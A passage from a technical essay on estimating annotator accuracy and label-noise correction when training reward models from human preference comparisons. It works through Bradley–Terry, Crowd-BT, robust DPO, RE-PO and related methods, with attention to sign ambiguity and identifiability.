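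These three percentages are enough to calculate the size of the reliability. Let m_AB = 2P(A over B) − 1 = θ tanh(Δ_AB/2), and define m_BC and m_AC in the same way. The gaps add up, and the addition formula for tanh gives

m_AC = (m_AB + m_BC) / (1 + m_AB m_BC / θ²)

Solving for θ²,

θ² = m_AB m_BC m_AC / (m_AB + m_BC − m_AC)

In the example, m_AB and m_BC are 0.370 and m_AC is 0.609, so θ² is 0.64 and θ is either 0.8 or −0.8. The annotator is therefore right either 90% or 10% of the time. Like its counterpart for three annotators, this formula for three responses gives only the square of θ.

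Estimating θ this way can take a great many comparisons. For an annotator with an accuracy of 0.9, the table shows how many judgments of each of the three pairs the analyst needs before the difference between the true probability and the error-free prediction reaches two standard errors.

| Gap A–B and B–C | Gap A–C | True P(A over C) | Error-free prediction | Judgments of each pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
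| 0.5 | 1 | 68.5% | 68.9% | about 160,000 |
| 1 | 2 | 80.5% | 82.5% | about 3,300 |
| 2 | 4 | 88.6% | 94.4% | about 160 |
| 4 | 8 | 90.0% | 98.4% | about 55 |

At gaps of 1 and 2, the analyst needs almost 10,000 judgments in total. Even if they knew the probabilities for A–B and B–C exactly, they would need about 1,500 judgments of A against C. Pairs with large gaps are far more informative, because almost every choice of the worse response in those pairs is a mistake. Datasets built from two good responses to the same prompt have few pairs with large gaps.

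The estimate also depends on the shape of the Bradley–Terry curve. Chen and colleagues note that the Thurstone model, which uses the normal curve instead of the logistic one, gives very similar results. This is true of rankings but less true of accuracies. Suppose an annotator follows the Bradley–Terry model with gaps of 1, 1 and 2 and makes no errors. An analyst who fits a Thurstone model with reversals to the same probabilities will conclude that the annotator is about 96% accurate. The apparent 4% error rate comes entirely from the difference between the curves.

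A reward model can replace repeated comparisons if it restricts how rewards depend on the responses. In the simplest case, the reward is β times a single feature, and P − 1/2 = (θ/2) tanh(βx/2), where x is the difference in the feature. Duan and colleagues studied this model with four unknowns. Randomising the order removes two of them by making the intercept zero and sensitivity equal to specificity, so two different non-zero sizes of x are enough instead of four. For x = 1 and x = 2, the ratio of the two values of P − 1/2 falls steadily from 2 to 1 as the size of β grows, so the ratio determines the size of β. The sign of β remains unknown.

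If x always has the same size, we can't separate θ and β because we have only one equation for both. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) explains how statisticians treat such exceptions in mixtures of these models. A model is strictly identifiable if every parameter value is unique up to label switching, and generically identifiable if this fails only for a negligible set of values. A dataset close to one of the exceptions still causes problems in practice, as the first row of the table illustrates with 160,000 judgments.

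### A separate gap for every pair

If the reward model can choose the gap for each pair freely, the information about accuracy disappears. Take the recorded probabilities of 68.5% and 80.5% again, but suppose that they belong to two unrelated pairs. For any reliability θ′ large enough to allow those probabilities, the gap

Δ′ = 2 artanh[(2P − 1)/θ′]

reproduces P exactly, where artanh is the inverse of tanh. An accuracy of 0.9 fits with gaps of 1 and 2. So does an accuracy of 0.85 with gaps of 1.18 and 2.67, and so does perfect accuracy with gaps of 0.78 and 1.42. The last of these is the solution that ordinary training would approach, and it illustrates a remark by Fang and colleagues that the Bradley–Terry model absorbs disagreement by shrinking the gaps. All we can say is that the accuracy is at least 80.5% or at most 19.5%.

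With one label per pair, even that limit disappears, because nobody observes the 80.5%. The likelihood is highest when every annotator has perfect accuracy and every gap is enormous and points towards the response the annotator chose, because each recorded label then has a probability close to 1. The fit is equally good if every annotator is always wrong and every gap points the other way.

Rewards become even less certain if other influences on the choices can also vary freely from pair to pair. In *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026), annotators give limited attention to the rewards and otherwise follow a default that can differ between pairs. The paper proves that for any rewards, including reversed ones, some set of defaults reproduces all the choice probabilities. A larger network, a Bayesian prior or more labels of the same kind therefore cannot recover the true rewards unless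 something also restricts the defaults.

Real reward models are more flexible than a model with a single feature but less flexible than one that fits a separate reward gap to every pair. The gaps are linked because the network scores new responses using what it learned from others, but it has enough parameters to reshape the reward scale in many ways. The resulting estimate of accuracy therefore depends partly on how strongly developers restrict the network.

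### Accuracy and closeness

Collecting several labels per comparison does not fully solve the problem. The agreement formula is based on the Dawid–Skene model, which assumes that each comparison has one true answer that all annotators try to report. Crowd-BT multiplies the probabilities of labels even when they concern the same pair. It therefore assumes that each annotator independently draws a preference from the Bradley–Terry model and then records it with accuracy η_k. Under this assumption, even error-free annotators can disagree.

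Count a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1. At a given gap, annotator i's label averages θ_i tanh(Δ/2), which equals θ_i[2σ(Δ) − 1]. If the annotators draw separately, multiplying two of these averages and then averaging over the whole dataset gives

c_ij = θ_i θ_j κ, where κ = E[(2σ(Δ) − 1)²]

Here c_ij is again the agreement rate minus the disagreement rate. κ measures how far apart the responses are in quality, from 0 when all pairs are tied to nearly 1 when all gaps are large. For example, κ is 0.5 if every gap is about 1.76, which means an error-free annotator chooses the better response 85% of the time.

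The formula for three annotators now gives κθ₁² instead of θ₁², which shrinks every reliability estimate to √κ times its true value. When κ = 0.5, each estimate is about 71% of the true value.

| True accuracy | True reliability | Apparent reliability | Apparent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.28 | 0.64 |

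Since κ is positive, closeness does not change the sign of any reliability or the ranking of the annotators. However, we can no longer tell whether disagreement comes from careless annotators or difficult comparisons. For example, the agreement among the research-report experts, which fitted an accuracy of 83%, also fits experts who make no errors if κ is 0.43.

Agreement rates do not reveal the problem even with more annotators. Every c_ij is still a product of two numbers, one for each annotator, so the Dawid–Skene model fits all the rates perfectly. With four labels per comparison, an analyst can also check how often all four agree or split two to two, since these frequencies depend on how much the gaps vary. But if all gaps have the same size, even the complete set of votes is identical to what less accurate annotators with a shared truth would produce.

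Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Achieving Budget-optimality with Adaptive Schemes in Crowdsourcing*, use the same structure for yes/no questions. Each question has a probability q that a perfect annotator would answer yes, which corresponds to σ(Δ), and each annotator then records the answer with some accuracy. They measure the questions' average clarity by E[(2q − 1)²], which is κ, and assume whoever commissions the labels knows this number beforehand. They also assume average reliability is positive, which fixes the direction.

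Agreement on pairs with large gaps would be more informative. For annotators with accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8, Crowd-BT predicts agreement of 55% at a gap of 1, 64% at a gap of 2 and 72% at a gap of 4, approaching 74% as the gap grows. At that limit, closeness no longer affects agreement, and the agreement formula correctly gives how far each accuracy is from one half. In the three-day retest, the ChatGPT users repeated 73.9% of their strong preferences. If those pairs were at the limit and the two judgments were independent, the users' accuracy would be about 85%, or 15% in the mirror image. If the gaps were smaller, the accuracy would be further from one half. If the users remembered any of their earlier answers, 85% would be too high.

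Researchers do not always distinguish the two causes. *Crowd-PrefRL* (2024) simulates annotators of varying competence who also reverse up to 20% of their answers, and reports a single error rate for each, mostly between 15% and 40%. This range is meant to resemble the 12% to 37% that an earlier study observed in people. An error rate of 30% could come from an annotator who often misclicks or from a careful one who had to judge close pairs.

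The distinction matters to a developer who estimates accuracy from agreement and then uses the estimate in Crowd-BT, because this procedure counts the closeness of the responses twice, once as annotator error and once in the Bradley–Terry formula. The annotator whose true accuracy is 90% but who appears to be 78% accurate chooses the better response 68.5% of the time when the true gap is 1. With the wrong accuracy, the gap must be 1.56 for the model to produce that rate. When the true gap is 2, the annotator chooses the better response 80.5% of the time. No gap can produce this rate, because in the model an annotator with 78% accuracy never chooses the better response more than 78% of the time.

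## Training a reward model when annotator accuracy is unknown

Several methods fit the rewards and the accuracies together, which avoids counting closeness twice. The likelihood is still the same for r and −r, so each method has to choose between them by other means, usually a constant, a starting value or a rule for discarding labels.

Ordinary Bradley–Terry training selects one of the two solutions by minimising −log σ(Δ), where Δ is again the reward difference in favour of the chosen response. This is equivalent to fixing η at 1 for every annotator. A developer who fixed η at 0 would minimise −log σ(−Δ) and get the same rewards with their signs reversed, at the same loss. Fixing η removes the second solution, but the rewards then follow the recorded choices whether or not those choices reflect true preferences.

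### Correcting for a known error rate

Suppose instead that the developer knows the share ε of labels that are wrong, and that this share is the same for every pair. Write ℓ(Δ) for −log σ(Δ). The corrected loss is

[(1 − ε)ℓ(Δ) − εℓ(−Δ)] / (1 − 2ε)

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan introduced it for preference data in 2024 under the name robust DPO. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model by treating β log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] as the reward of response y.

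To see why the correction works, let Δ be the gap in favour of the response that the annotator truly prefers. The label is right with probability 1 − ε. With probability ε it is wrong, and Δ changes sign in the formula. The average loss is

{(1 − ε)[(1 − ε)ℓ(Δ) − εℓ(−Δ)] + ε[(1 − ε)ℓ(−Δ) − εℓ(Δ)]} / (1 − 2ε)

= [(1 − ε)² − ε²]ℓ(Δ) / (1 − 2ε)

= ℓ(Δ)

The terms in ℓ(−Δ) cancel, and (1 − ε)² − ε² equals 1 − 2ε, so the noisy labels give, on average, the same loss as correct labels would.

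At ε = 1/2 the denominator is zero and no correction exists, because the labels are random. The correction also causes problems well below ε = 1/2. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye et al., 2026) compares the gradients of several DPO variants. Ordinary DPO weights each label by 1 − σ(Δ), which is never more than 1, and robust DPO adds ε/(1 − 2ε) to that weight. The addition is 0.125 at ε = 0.1, 2 at ε = 0.4 and 24.5 at ε = 0.49. It does not depend on Δ, so training keeps widening the gap on a pair that the model already ranks with near certainty. If the network can fit each pair separately and each pair has one label, the corrected loss has no minimum.

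Entering 1 − ε in place of ε gives

[εℓ(Δ) − (1 − ε)ℓ(−Δ)] / (2ε − 1) = [(1 − ε)ℓ(−Δ) − εℓ(Δ)] / (1 − 2ε)

which is the original corrected loss with −Δ in place of Δ. A developer who enters 0.9 instead of 0.1 therefore trains the model towards −r. The training loss can fall just as low as with the right setting, so comparing losses won't reveal the mistake. An error rate on the correct side of 1/2 does much less harm when it is inexact. If 20% of labels are wrong and the developer enters 10%, the average loss is 0.875ℓ(Δ) + 0.125ℓ(−Δ), as if one label in eight were still wrong.

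### Estimating the error rate during training

Crowd-BT, RE-PO and flipping-aware DPO, the method of Xu and colleagues, estimate the error rate instead of asking for it. All three use Crowd-BT's probability of a recorded choice,

P = ηp + (1 − η)(1 − p)

where p is the model's probability that the recorded choice is the true preference. Crowd-BT and RE-PO have one η for each annotator. Flipping-aware DPO has one for each pair, which it calculates by logistic regression from the lengths of the two responses, how probable the language model finds them, and their rewards. These features don't depend on which response the annotator chose.

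RE-PO, which Cao and colleagues published at the ICLR conference in 2026, uses the EM algorithm. The first step calculates the probability that each label is correct:

w = ηp / [ηp + (1 − η)(1 − p)]

For an annotator with an estimated accuracy of 0.9, w is 0.90 if the model has no opinion about the pair, 0.32 if it gives the recorded choice a probability of 5%, and 0.08 if it gives it 1%. The second step updates the language model by minimising

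−[w log p + (1 − w) log(1 − p)]

and sets each η_k to the average w of that annotator's labels. Since recalculating the averages over the whole dataset would be slow, Cao and colleagues work in small batches. After each batch they replace η_k by 0.9 times its old value plus 0.1 times the annotator's average w in the batch.

The three methods also share a gradient. With w freshly calculated, the RE-PO loss pushes the gap towards the recorded choice with a force of

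w − p = (2η − 1) p(1 − p) / P

This is also the gradient of log P, which Crowd-BT maximises directly. It matches the weight that Xu and colleagues derive for their method, with 1 − ε in place of η. The table compares it with the other two losses. A negative number means the label pushes the model away from the recorded choice.

| Model's probability of the recorded choice | Ordinary loss | Corrected loss, ε = 0.1 | Shared gradient, η = 0.9 | Corrected loss, ε = 0.9 | Shared gradient, η = 0.1 |
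|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.04 | −1.08 | −0.27 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.40 | −0.63 | −0.40 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 1.08 | 0.27 | −0.18 | −0.04 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 1.12 | 0.07 | −0.14 | −0.01 |

The ordinary and corrected losses produce the largest gradients for the labels to which the model assigns the lowest probability. The shared gradient is close to zero for these labels, which limits the damage from misclicks on obvious pairs.

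Since p(1 − p)/P is never negative, the direction of optimization depends only on whether η is above 1/2. This contradicts Cao and colleagues' statement that a low w "flips the optimization direction" towards the true preference. If η is above 1/2, even a label to which the model assigns a probability of 1% still pulls the model slightly towards the recorded choice. An η below 1/2 reverses the pull for all labels with that η.

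### What the starting values decide

Chen and colleagues fit Crowd-BT by alternately updating the rewards and each annotator's accuracy, η. They start every annotator at η = 1, so the first round is ordinary Bradley–Terry training and the majority of the labels sets the direction of the rewards. They recommend this start if the average annotator is better than random. If bad annotators may dominate, they advise testing each annotator on a few gold samples and starting η at the share answered correctly.

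They tested both starts on 100 simulated items and 100 annotators, with 400 pairs and ten labels per pair. The gold start used five pairs. The table gives the share of item pairs that each fitted ranking ordered correctly.

| Average accuracy of annotators | Ordinary Bradley–Terry | Crowd-BT, starting at 1 | Crowd-BT, starting from gold pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.909 | 88.2% | 89.9% | 89.9% |
| 0.667 | 80.0% | 86.9% | 86.9% |
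| 0.500 | 54.2% | 84.9% | 85.0% |
| 0.333 | 17.1% | 10.9% | 89.7% |
| 0.166 | 14.4% | 12.2% | 87.8% |

At an average accuracy of 0.333, reversing the ranking from the all-ones start would make it correct on 89.1% of pairs. The algorithm had learned the items' order about as well as it did from the gold start, but in reverse. In the last row, reversing the ranking gives 87.8%, the same as the gold start.

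Luck probably contributed to the all-ones start's apparent success in the 0.500 row. Chen and colleagues drew the accuracies from a distribution symmetric around 1/2, so the average of the 100 annotators was as likely to fall just below 1/2 as just above it. In this draw, ordinary training ordered 54.2% of pairs correctly, which was enough for the all-ones start to begin above 1/2. With another draw, it could have begun at 46% and ended near 15%.

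When no expert is available, Chen and colleagues suggest treating a pair as gold if more than ten annotators judged it and at least 90% agreed. This substitute fails when most annotators reverse the truth, which is when it is most needed. They will agree on the wrong answer, and the "gold" pairs will support the reversed ranking.

In RE-PO, the starting accuracies must lie between 0.5 and 1. Cao and colleagues warn that the method might fail if the language model started out badly misaligned, because it could then trust incorrect labels. With DPO, however, the starting accuracy matters more directly than the model. At the start of training π equals π₀, so every reward is zero and p is 1/2 for every pair, whatever the model. The first push towards each recorded choice is therefore η − 1/2, which is 0.4 for a starting accuracy of 0.9 and 0.05 for 0.55. A starting accuracy of 0.45 would push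 the model away from every recorded choice, and one of exactly 0.5, which the stated range allows, would not move the model at all. Some of the other losses that RE-PO can use compare the language model's own probabilities without reference to π₀, so with those losses the original model does influence the direction from the first step.

Flipping-aware DPO puts no upper limit on the error rate, so it too has two solutions. Reversing the sign of every coefficient in the regression turns each error rate ε into 1 − ε, and reversing the rewards as well restores the fit. Xu and colleagues rely on the observation that networks learn general patterns before they memorise individual errors. They first fit the error model in a warm-up, using what the language model has learned early in training. Which solution training reaches therefore depends on the patterns the network learns first from the recorded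 choices. On one dataset with 20% of the labels reversed, accuracy was 77.0–85.0% without the warm-up and 96.8–98.6% with it.

Because ε depends on the pair, the method could also infer the correct preference for some kinds of pairs and the reverse for others. If annotators usually choose the longer response when the lengths differ greatly, the method can infer either that people prefer long responses or that they prefer short ones and most labels on such pairs are errors. A flexible reward model can represent either preference without changing its rewards elsewhere.

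### What the convergence theorems assume

RE-PO has a theorem that the estimated accuracy converges to the true one from any starting value strictly between 0 and 1. The theorem assumes that the preference model is already perfectly calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match those of the true preferences, and that these probabilities are not all 1/2. The starting value can therefore still matter when the rewards are unknown. Once they are known, the log-likelihood of η_k has a single peak, and the EM updates converge to it.

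RE-PO's estimate of an annotator's accuracy depends on the model's preference probabilities being correct. Suppose people truly prefer A to B 90% of the time and an annotator's accuracy, η, is 0.8. The dataset then shows A over B in 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of comparisons. Given a model with the correct probability of 90%, RE-PO solves 0.9η + 0.1(1 − η) = 0.74 and finds η = 0.8. If the model's probability is 80%, the solution is 0.9, and if it is 99%, the solution is about 0.74. If the model has the preference backwards and gives A a probability of 10%, the updates converge to 0.2 from any starting value. The theorem therefore shows how to get the accuracies from correct rewards, but not how to find both at once, a problem Cao and colleagues leave open for models that are significantly misaligned.

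Xu and colleagues prove that minimising their loss on noisy labels gives the same rewards as training on clean ones, provided the error rates are correct. They also prove that gradient descent finds the coefficients of the error model at a steady rate if the preference probabilities are correct. Each theorem assumes what the other concludes, so together they don't show that alternating between training the reward model and fitting the error model reaches the true solution.

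Shejole and colleagues make no such assumption for BoRaEM, their algorithm for the Boltzmann model, but they prove only that each round comes close to the best solution of that round's problem and that the rounds converge to a stationary point of the likelihood. The true solution and its mirror image are equally good stationary points. The proof also requires all rewards to lie between −0.1 and 0.1. With competence at most 1, no annotator would then choose either item in a pair more than 55% of the time, whereas choice probabilities vary much more widely in most preference data.

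### RE-PO's results on language models

Cao and colleagues applied RE-PO to four training losses and two language models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. They tested the trained models on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges responses against a reference. The table gives win rates in percent, adjusted for response length. Label smoothing is a simpler remedy that assumes a fixed share of wrong labels.

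| Training loss | Mistral, standard | Mistral, smoothing | Mistral, RE-PO | Llama, standard | Llama, smoothing | Llama, RE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 28.5 | 29.7 | 35.5 | 40.8 | 41.3 | 44.1 |
| IPO | 30.8 | 29.7 | 32.9 | 43.6 | 40.3 | 48.3 |
| SimPO | 28.3 | 26.5 | 30.4 | 44.5 | 48.1 | 46.9 |
| CPO | 26.3 | 28.5 | 27.6 | 35.9 | 35.3 | 40.1 |

RE-PO beat the standard loss in all eight comparisons and beat label smoothing in six. Before this training, the win rates were 21.1% for Mistral and 29.7% for Llama. Training towards a reversed reward would probably lower them further, so the results are good evidence that the reward was not reversed, at least by the judge's ratings.

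RE-PO's results reveal little about annotators, because the datasets don't record who gave each label. Cao and colleagues treated all the labels as the work of one virtual annotator, on the grounds that a pool of annotators has an average accuracy. This is reasonable if the annotators worked on similar pairs. But a method with a single accuracy estimate, η, cannot distinguish careful annotators from careless ones, so the gains must come from treating individual labels differently. For IPO, part of the gain may also come from a change of loss, because RE-PO replaces IPO's usual squared error with a logistic loss.

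The MultiPref dataset identifies the 227 annotators in its training data. RE-PO estimated a separate accuracy η for each annotator and raised DPO's win rate from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral and from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama. The gains were similar when a different language model was the judge. Most annotators had estimated accuracies close to 1, but a minority had much lower ones.

Cao and colleagues repeated the MultiPref runs with starting accuracies of 0.80, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99. The group of unreliable annotators appeared each time, which suggests that their choices really were unusual. But the main group's estimated accuracies were closer to 1 when the starting value was higher, so the data alone did not determine them. The formula for w suggests why. While the model gives both responses in a pair about the same probability of being preferred, w is nearly equal to η, and the update barely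 changes η. Later, a model that has memorised the labels gives every recorded choice a high probability, which raises w and η for all annotators.

They also varied the starting accuracy for DPO with Mistral on the data without annotator identities.

| Starting accuracy | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 30.9% | 12.3% |
| 0.90 | 35.5% | 14.7% |
| 0.75 | 31.1% | 12.4% |
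| 0.55 | 31.4% | 11.8% |

All four runs, each starting from a different estimate of annotator accuracy, improved on standard DPO's 28.5% on AlpacaEval 2. However, only the run that started at 0.90 achieved the 7-point gain reported in the paper's abstract. The others gained between 2.4 and 2.9 points. Cao and colleagues tried no starting estimate below 0.55, so every run began by assuming that annotators are better than chance. The test shows that the method tolerates a poor estimate of annotator accuracy, provided the developer is right about that assumption.

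### How BoRaEM's sign was settled

To fit the competences b_k and the rewards, BoRaEM uses a mathematical device called Pólya–Gamma augmentation, which replaces the logistic likelihood with a series of weighted least-squares problems. In each round, the algorithm computes a weight v for every comparison from the current value of u = b_kΔ:

v = tanh(u/2) / (2u), or 1/4 when u is 0

It then alternates between two updates. With the rewards fixed, each annotator's competence is

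b_k = Σ Δ / (2 Σ vΔ²)

where the sums run over that annotator's comparisons and Δ is the reward of the chosen item minus that of the rejected one. With the competences fixed, the rewards are the solution of a set of linear equations. In practice, Shejole and colleagues also add a term to the denominator that draws the competence of annotators with few comparisons towards zero.

They start all rewards at zero and all competences at 0.8, which they call a neutral assumption. This treats all annotators alike, but it determines which way the rewards are ordered. The first update that changes the rewards gives higher rewards to items that win more often. Starting the competences at −0.8 would give those items lower rewards, and the two runs would remain mirror images throughout, as in the heart-attack model.

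This makes the simulations by Shejole and colleagues hard to interpret. They drew competences uniformly between −1 and 1, so annotators were on average no better or worse than chance. In one experiment with 500 annotators, the average competence in a given draw would typically differ from zero by only about 0.03, and it would be negative half the time. An algorithm that starts from positive competence should then often return the ranking in reverse, and its average performance over ten random draws should be close to chance, but they report high performance. The chance that all ten draws had a positive average is about one in a thousand, so something else must have determined the sign.

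The paper does not state what that was, and rescaling the rewards cannot have done it. Shejole and colleagues also report that starting at a competence of b or −b gives identical performance, which they attribute to the symmetry of the likelihood. That symmetry makes the fit identical, but they measured performance by comparing the ranking with the truth. On their main dataset, a reversed ranking would order about 21% of pairs correctly instead of 79%. They report the same symmetry for Crowd-BT, although in Chen and colleagues' simulations changing only the starting values raised the score from 10.9% to 89.7%. A step in the evaluation may have used the true ranking to choose the better of the two directions, which would amount to using gold labels.

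The annotators in the real datasets were mostly right, so the results there don't depend on this question. In FaceAge, 4,091 people made about 250,000 judgments of which of two faces was older, and the true ages are known. BoRaEM ordered 79.21% of pairs correctly, compared with 79.17% for Crowd-BT and 79.01% for ordinary Bradley–Terry. On a much smaller set of judgments about reading difficulty, BoRaEM scored 69.59%, behind Crowd-BT at 70.02% but ahead of the ordinary model at 68.04%. Its clearest advantage over Crowd-BT on FaceAge was speed (7 seconds compared with 138).

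The people who collected FaceAge had already removed annotators who failed on pairs with a large age difference. These pairs served as gold labels, so outside information had made the remaining annotators better than chance before any algorithm was run on the data. This filtering probably explains why modelling competence gained only 0.2 percentage points.

Shejole and colleagues then added simulated spammers to FaceAge until they made up 44.4% of all annotators. Some chose at random, some always chose the same side of the screen and some gave reversed answers. BoRaEM and two other competence-based methods held up best, followed by Crowd-BT, while the ordinary model deteriorated sharply. This result is convincing for random and position-biased spammers, who don't favour the reversed ranking, but spammers who reverse their answers are a harder case. If 44.4% of annotators always reverse the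 truth, most labels are still right only if the original annotators are more than 90% accurate. Otherwise, starting with an accuracy estimate of 0.8 would lead to the reversed ranking, and the result again depends on how the method chooses between a ranking and its reverse.

Estimating competence can also make results worse. In simulations with competences between 0 and 1, where no annotator was reversed, the ordinary model did better than BoRaEM and Crowd-BT when comparisons were scarce, because it had fewer quantities to estimate.

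### Keeping the labels that fit together

Other methods look for labels that contradict the rest. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) propose RGPO in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*. RGPO uses the EM algorithm to estimate how reliable annotators are and to infer a true label for each pair from their conflicting answers. It then gives more weight in training to pairs on which annotators agree. Huang and colleagues tested RGPO on MultiPref and compared it with discarding pairs about which the annotators themselves were unsure. Performance fell when they removed the weighting by agreement. Favouring agreement makes sense when annotators are mostly right, but it can also give more weight to mistakes they share.

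Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, look for agreement between similar responses instead of between annotators. Their method, SelectiveRM, learns from labels on single responses, not pairs. It matches each label to the model's predictions. The penalty for a match rises with the difference in meaning between the labeled response and the response the prediction is for, and with the disagreement between label and prediction. Optimal transport finds the matching with the lowest total penalty. SelectiveRM leaves the data with the highest penalties unmatched and doesn't train on it. The method worked best when the share of data it kept was roughly one minus the label error rate, so the developer again needs some idea of how many labels are wrong.

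When some training labels were artificially reversed, SelectiveRM had a lower squared error than sixteen alternatives on each of three datasets. On the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, the error fell from 0.089 with ordinary training to 0.057. Language models trained with its reward models were also somewhat safer. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes correct labels are more consistent with one another than wrong ones, and that systematic errors could violate this assumption. Entering a high error rate wouldn't help in that case, because SelectiveRM can discard labels but, unlike the corrected loss, can't reverse them. If 90% of labels were reversed and the developer kept only 10%, the method would keep the most consistent tenth, which would be mostly reversed labels.

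Pan and colleagues also used the program Cleanlab to estimate the share of wrong labels in public datasets. The estimates range from 1.4% for PKU-SafeRLHF to 48% for SHP. HH-RLHF, whose labels come from human choices as SHP's do, is at 39%. These estimates do not measure annotator accuracy, because a program that looks at each response separately may flag a good response as mislabelled when it lost to an even better one.

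### Tests against known accuracies

A higher win rate doesn't show that a method has estimated accuracy correctly. The shared gradient reduces the influence of implausible labels for any accuracy estimate η between 1/2 and 1, so a wrong estimate in that range can still improve training. To check the estimates, experimenters need data in which they know which labels are wrong.

Chen and colleagues compared Crowd-BT's estimates of annotator accuracy with the true values, using simulated annotators who were right two-thirds of the time on average. The correlation was about 0.95 to 0.97. The mirror-image solution would have given an equally strong negative correlation, so the result confirms both the ranking of the annotators and its direction in a case where the better-than-chance assumption holds.

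To test RE-PO, Cao and colleagues treated GPT-4o's labels as correct and reversed some labels in copies of the UltraFeedback dataset. With either one or two simulated annotators, the estimated accuracies stayed close to the true ones as errors were added. This is the best evidence that the method can recover annotator accuracy while training a language model. However, the conditions were favourable because both annotators labelled the same pairs, one had no added errors, and the errors were random. None of these conditions is guaranteed for MultiPref's 227 annotators, whose true accuracies are unknown.

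Xu and colleagues simulated errors that depend on the pair by computing an error probability from each pair's features and reversing the label wherever that probability exceeded 0.8. They adjusted the error model so that between 10% and 40% of labels were reversed. The estimated error probabilities had a correlation of 0.94 with the true ones. With 40% of UltraFeedback labels reversed, a small language model trained with flipping-aware DPO ranked 70.8% of clean test pairs correctly, compared with 51.9% for ordinary DPO and 47.7% for robust DPO. Robust DPO was at a disadvantage because it assumes that all pairs have the same error rate. Flipping-aware DPO used an error model of the same logistic form as the one that produced the errors, although Xu and colleagues made its task harder by giving it only the lengths of the responses. Real annotators' mistakes may not follow any such formula.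 Without added errors, flipping-aware DPO still did better than ordinary DPO, at 73.1% against 68.2%, but that comparison does not test whether the estimated error rates were accurate.

A model can rank items better without estimating annotator accuracy well, as Chen and colleagues' own data on reading difficulty illustrate. Crowd-BT ordered 69.8% of pairs correctly, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. But it also estimated that about half of the 624 annotators were perfect. Each had judged only about 20 pairs on average, which is too few to show that an annotator is perfect, since someone who is 90% accurate has a 12% chance of judging 20 pairs without an error.

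## Why average accuracy above one half is not enough

Crowd-BT and RE-PO give each annotator one accuracy that applies to every comparison. But people are more accurate on some comparisons than on others. Someone who can tell which of two emails is more polite may have no idea which of two proofs is correct. So an annotator can be right most of the time overall and still usually choose the worse response on certain kinds of comparison.

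### When the majority choice is right

For each comparison x of responses A and B, let η(x) be the annotators' accuracy. With η(x) in place of a constant η, the Crowd-BT formula gives

P(A over B) − 1/2 = [2η(x) − 1] × [σ(Δ) − 1/2]

The term σ(Δ) − 1/2 is positive when A has the higher reward and negative when B does. If η(x) is above 1/2, then 2η(x) − 1 is positive and doesn't change that sign, so annotators choose the better response more than half the time. If annotators are better than chance on every comparison, a developer could identify the better response in each pair by collecting enough labels and taking the majority, without estimating anyone's accuracy. If accuracy were 95% on some pairs and 55% on others, the majorities would differ in size but would still favor the better response.

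Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to put responses in the right order, a property they call order consistency. A model that orders every pair correctly will give its highest score to the same candidate response as the true reward, even if its scores are on a different scale. They assume that the probability of a correct label is between 0.5 and 1 and rises with the reward gap, which means labels are better than chance on every comparison. Their theorem about learning the order from noisy labels requires much higher label accuracy than the majority argument does. With an error tolerance of 0.05, labels on nearly all pairs must be at least 97.3% accurate for the theorem to guarantee the right order on slightly under 80% of pairs.

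A reward model can rank responses wrongly even when the majority label is correct for every pair, because it has to fit many comparisons with one score per response. Suppose A's reward is 2 above B's and B's is 2 above C's. Annotators are 95% accurate when they compare B with C, but only 55% accurate on the two pairs that include A. They choose A over B 53.8% of the time, A over C 54.8% and B over C 84.3%. With equal numbers of each comparison, a Bradley–Terry model ranks responses by their average win rate, which is 54% for A and 65% for B. It therefore ranks B first, although the majority correctly prefers A to B. Preference datasets rarely compare one response so often, but training a network that scores responses by shared features involves similar trade-offs.

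Nishimori and colleagues reach the same condition through the choice of loss. They use symmetric losses, for which ℓ(Δ) + ℓ(−Δ) is always the same constant K. One example is the sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + e^Δ), for which K is 1. If Δ is the gap in favour of the truly preferred response, the average loss on noisy labels is

η(x)ℓ(Δ) + [1 − η(x)]ℓ(−Δ) = [2η(x) − 1]ℓ(Δ) + [1 − η(x)]K

When accuracy η is the same for every comparison and above 1/2, this loss on noisy labels is the loss on correct labels multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. The same reward minimises both, so the developer doesn't need to know η. Nishimori and colleagues prove this for error rates that do not depend on the comparison, and acknowledge that real error rates probably do. When accuracy varies, each comparison x has weight 2η(x) − 1, which is negative wherever annotators are usually wrong.

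Low accuracy, even above 1/2, increases the number of labels needed to learn the true preferences. In one of Nishimori and colleagues' experiments, a network learned from 10,000 pairs of handwritten digits, in which the larger digit was usually preferred. When they reversed 40% of the labels, accuracy on new pairs fell from 89.8% to 58.3% with the usual logistic loss, and from 91.2% to 68.8% with the sigmoid loss. In both cases, the labels were still correct more often than not, but there were too few of them. The number of labels needed to find the majority choice grows roughly as 1/(2η − 1)², where η is the annotators' accuracy, so annotators with 60% accuracy must supply about 16 times as many as annotators with 90%. If annotators are only 40% accurate, collecting more labels makes the majority choice more likely to be wrong.

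### Wrong on one comparison in five

Suppose annotators are 90% accurate on 80% of comparisons and 30% accurate on the other 20%. Their average accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. With responses in random order, all the average versions of the better-than-chance assumption hold. But on the difficult 20%, 2η(x) − 1 is −0.4. If the better response in one of these pairs has a reward 2 higher than the other's, annotators choose it only 34.8% of the time. A flexible reward model trained in the ordinary way then learns a gap of −0.63 instead of 2 and ranks the pair backwards.

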